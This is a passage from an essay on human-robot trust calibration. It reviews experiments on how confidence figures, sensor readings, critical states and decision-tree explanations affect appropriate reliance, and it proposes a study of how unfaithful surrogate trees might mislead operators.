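Despite these results, participants rated the robot with decision-tree explanations as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. Those who saw only the tree that chose the robot's actions also trusted it more. The robot's program was the same each time, so its competence can't explain the higher ratings. The higher trust may have been appropriate if people had trusted the robot too little before, but the experiment didn't measure whether they relied on it at the right moments.

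### Explanations from a robot that makes mistakes

An experiment with a faulty robot comes closer to measuring appropriate trust. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill asked people to search simulated buildings with a robot that first declared each building safe or dangerous. A person who entered a dangerous building without protective gear died in the game and had to restart the mission. Wearing the gear everywhere was safe, but putting it on took time.

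One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed people, so the robot occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Some participants received only the robot's verdict, while others also received its confidence, for example 78%, or the readings of its chemical sensor, camera and microphone. The analysis covered 140 people.

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, the same researchers (2016) report these results again and add a group that received readings only from the chemical sensor and the camera. The published averages for the faulty robot also allow an estimate of $r$ and $s$. Let $C$ be the share of decisions in which people followed the robot, $K$ the share in which they decided correctly, and $e$ the robot's error rate. When the robot is right, following it and deciding correctly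 are the same thing. When it is wrong, they are opposites. Therefore $K - C = e(2s - 1)$, which gives

$$s = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{K - C}{2e}, \qquad r = \frac{K - es}{1 - e}.$$

Wang and colleagues give an error rate of 16.7%. The last two columns are estimates from these formulas:

| Explanation | Trust (1 to 7) | Followed the robot | Decided correctly | Relied when it was right ($r$) | Stepped in when it was wrong ($s$) |
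|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 78% | 43% |
| Two sensors | 4.28 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 81% | 41% |
| Three sensors | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 91% | 67% |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 96% | 72% |

The estimates are rough because people who died had to repeat buildings, which could change the share of mistakes they faced. They still suggest that the confidence figures and the three-sensor readings improved both rates. People became better at choosing when to follow the robot, rather than just following it more often. Always obeying the faulty robot would have been right about 83% of the time, and people given no explanation decided correctly less often than that.

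The two-sensor readings didn't help because people couldn't tell from them when the camera had missed someone. With a third sensor, people could compare the camera's reading with the microphone's. The confidence figure helped because it fell when the robot's sensors disagreed. An ordinary decision tree shows which action the robot will choose but not how likely that action is to be a mistake. An engineer could add this information by labelling each leaf with how often the robot failed in tests that reached it.

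Trust ratings reflected how well the robot worked much less accurately than people's decisions did. Participants shown confidence figures rated their trust in the faulty robot at 6.15 on average, and in the perfect robot at 6.18. They also rated their understanding of the faulty robot's decision-making at 5.51, compared with 3.66 without an explanation. Wang and colleagues find this worrying because a confidence figure doesn't show how the robot reaches its decision and wouldn't help anyone find the broken camera.

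### Showing critical states instead of a tree

People may not need a model of the whole policy to decide when to step in. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing them what the robot does in situations where the choice of action matters most. They call a state critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value the robot has learned for action $a$, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. In the earlier walking example, a high step near a kerb has a value of 95 and a normal step 20, so the difference is $95 - 57.5 = 37.5$. On flat ground the values are 98 and 100, and the difference is 1. With a threshold of 10, people would see the robot at the kerb and not on flat ground. This is similar to VIPER's weighting, except that VIPER compares the best action with the worst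 one instead of the average.

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to errors in such a collection. They showed 72 participants made-up sets of critical states from *Pong*, or told them only that the policy won 95% of its games. Some sets were correct, while others included a wrong action, left out a critical state or included a state that wasn't critical. Participants then said whether they would take control in six situations.

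Wrong actions significantly lowered trust and led people to take control more often. Leaving out a critical state had no significant effect on trust, and there was only weak evidence that it led people to take control more often. Almost half of those who had seen only correct behaviour also took control in critical situations, although they didn't need to. With 72 people spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

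In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues used states from trained policies. They report that seeing critical states led to more appropriate trust than watching the robot act over time. But the method relies on the robot's own estimate of which states matter. If its policy doesn't treat a pedestrian away from a crossing as critical, the collection won't include one, and people will have to notice the omission themselves. The *Pong* results suggest that people may not react strongly to it. A decision tree with a missing branch could cause the same problem.

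### Restored trust and satisfied users

Two recent studies show that people's trust ratings are related to the explanations they receive, but neither measures whether that trust is appropriate.

In *When Robots Say No* (2025), Webb, Huang and colleagues had 38 people fight fires with a robot in a computer game. Halfway through, the robot didn't come when the player called it. Half of the players were told only that it was busy, and the other half were told that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, the robot was helping someone and came back after 30 seconds.

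Trust dropped sharply at first in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.89 among players who had received the reason, but only to 6.21 among the others. The robot behaved identically in both groups, so the difference came from the message. The message was true, and the recovery may well have been justified, but the experiment doesn't show whether a false reason would have restored trust just as well. It also couldn't show whether players relied on the robot at the right times, because some fires required its help.

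*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-legged robot that guides people with impaired vision. A language model described obstacles and upcoming movements in short phrases. Twelve participants, two blind or visually impaired and ten wearing eye masks, followed the robot along a corridor and then rated it. Satisfaction with the explanations correlated with trust in the robot at 0.949, where 1 is a perfect linear relation.

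Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. The correlation between satisfaction and trust can't establish this, because the same people gave both ratings just after the same walk, and someone who had enjoyed it might have rated everything highly. The correlation also doesn't show that satisfying explanations are accurate. In two of the three versions, the robot sometimes announced turns that weren't there, and one of these versions received the highest average ratings for both satisfaction and trust. One participant noticed a mismatch and was less satisfied. Both visually impaired participants said that the definite tone of the comments made them trust the robot more, but a definite tone can also make a false announcement more convincing.

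The robot couldn't allow for the space that the person behind it needed, and some participants had minor collisions with walls or support beams. Young and colleagues didn't measure whether people relied on the robot less where it was likely to lead them into an obstacle.

### How a readable tree could mislead people

Suppose a delivery robot stops for people except when it is turning left. Its engineer approximates the network that controls it with a small decision tree that leaves out this exception, so the tree shows the robot stopping for everyone. An operator reads the tree, finds it sensible and stops watching left turns. Her trust in the robot is now less appropriate than before she read the tree, even though she understood the tree perfectly.

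Lee and See help explain why this is plausible. They argue that people tend to trust a machine if they can understand its algorithm and the algorithm seems suited to the task. With a surrogate, however, people understand the tree rather than the network that controls the robot.

The argument consists of several claims, and the evidence for them varies:

| Claim | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
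| A tree can understate or leave out a fault in the network | Roth and colleagues' copied tree greatly understated how far the robot oscillated with its network | It is unclear how often this happens in trees that people use as explanations |
| Readers may not react to a missing fault | Missing critical states didn't significantly lower trust in Huang and colleagues' *Pong* experiment | The sample was small, and participants saw game states instead of a tree |
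| An explanation can raise trust without any change in the robot | This happened with Paleja and colleagues' trees and Webb and colleagues' message | Both explanations were true |
| A misleading explanation can raise trust | Lakkaraju and Bastani demonstrated this with legal experts and a bail-decision model | The experts couldn't watch the model at work, as people can with a robot |
| An unfaithful tree makes people step in less often when the robot is wrong | None of the experiments described here tested this | The whole claim |

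People can also learn from watching the robot itself, but this works best when its mistakes are frequent and harmless. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when people's observations don't match what they have inferred about a machine. An operator who sees the robot nearly hit someone on a left turn will probably stop trusting the decision tree. But she has to see the fault first, and if the robot meets a person on a left turn only once a month, the first mistake she sees may injure someone.

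An unfaithful tree can also make people trust a robot too little. Someone who judged Roth and colleagues' network by its crash-prone decision-tree copy might have refused to use the network, or kept needlessly interrupting it.

### An experiment that varies fidelity

The missing test needs the same robot for everyone and trees that differ in fidelity. It could use the delivery robot with the fault on left turns:

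1. **Prepare the trees.** One tree includes the fault. Another leaves it out. A third shows a fault on right turns that the robot doesn't have. All three have the same depth, number of leaves and wording, and all agree with the network on about 97% of ordinary steps. They differ in how well they match it when a person is near a turning robot.
2. **Form four groups.** Three groups each receive one of the trees, and a fourth receives none. Everyone watches the same recordings of ordinary driving.
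3. **Ask for decisions.** Participants watch 40 short simulated scenes that stop just before the robot acts. They either let it continue or stop it. The robot is about to act correctly in 30 scenes and to hit someone in ten. Unnecessary stops cost a little money, and collisions cost more.
4. **Delay the feedback.** Participants don't see what happens in the first 20 scenes. In the other 20 they see each outcome, which shows how quickly experience corrects the effect of a bad tree.
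5. **Measure trust separately.** The researchers calculate $r$ and $s$ for each group, and also ask participants to rate their trust and predict the robot's actions.

If unfaithful trees mislead people, the group whose tree leaves out the fault should step in less often on dangerous left turns than the group without a tree. The group whose tree includes the fault should step in more often there, without interrupting the robot more often elsewhere. Its members may well report less trust in the robot, which would be appropriate given the danger. The group whose tree shows the false fault should interrupt the robot unnecessarily on right turns. If all four groups behave alike, the trees didn't affect reliance, even if the groups' trust ratings differ.

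The experiment would need more people than most of those above. If 60% of people without a tree stop the robot in a dangerous scene and only 45% of those with the misleading tree do, the researchers need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes one such decision per person and the usual 5% significance level. Several decisions per person would reduce the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because a person who misses one mistake is likely to miss similar ones.

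The experiment should take place in a simulator, because it deliberately gives some people a false idea of when a robot will stop. The researchers could add a fifth group, which receives the misleading tree and a warning that its predictions often differ from the network's when a person is near a turning robot. If this group steps in as often as the group with the accurate tree, engineers could make an imperfect tree much safer by printing beside it how closely it matches the network in each dangerous situation.
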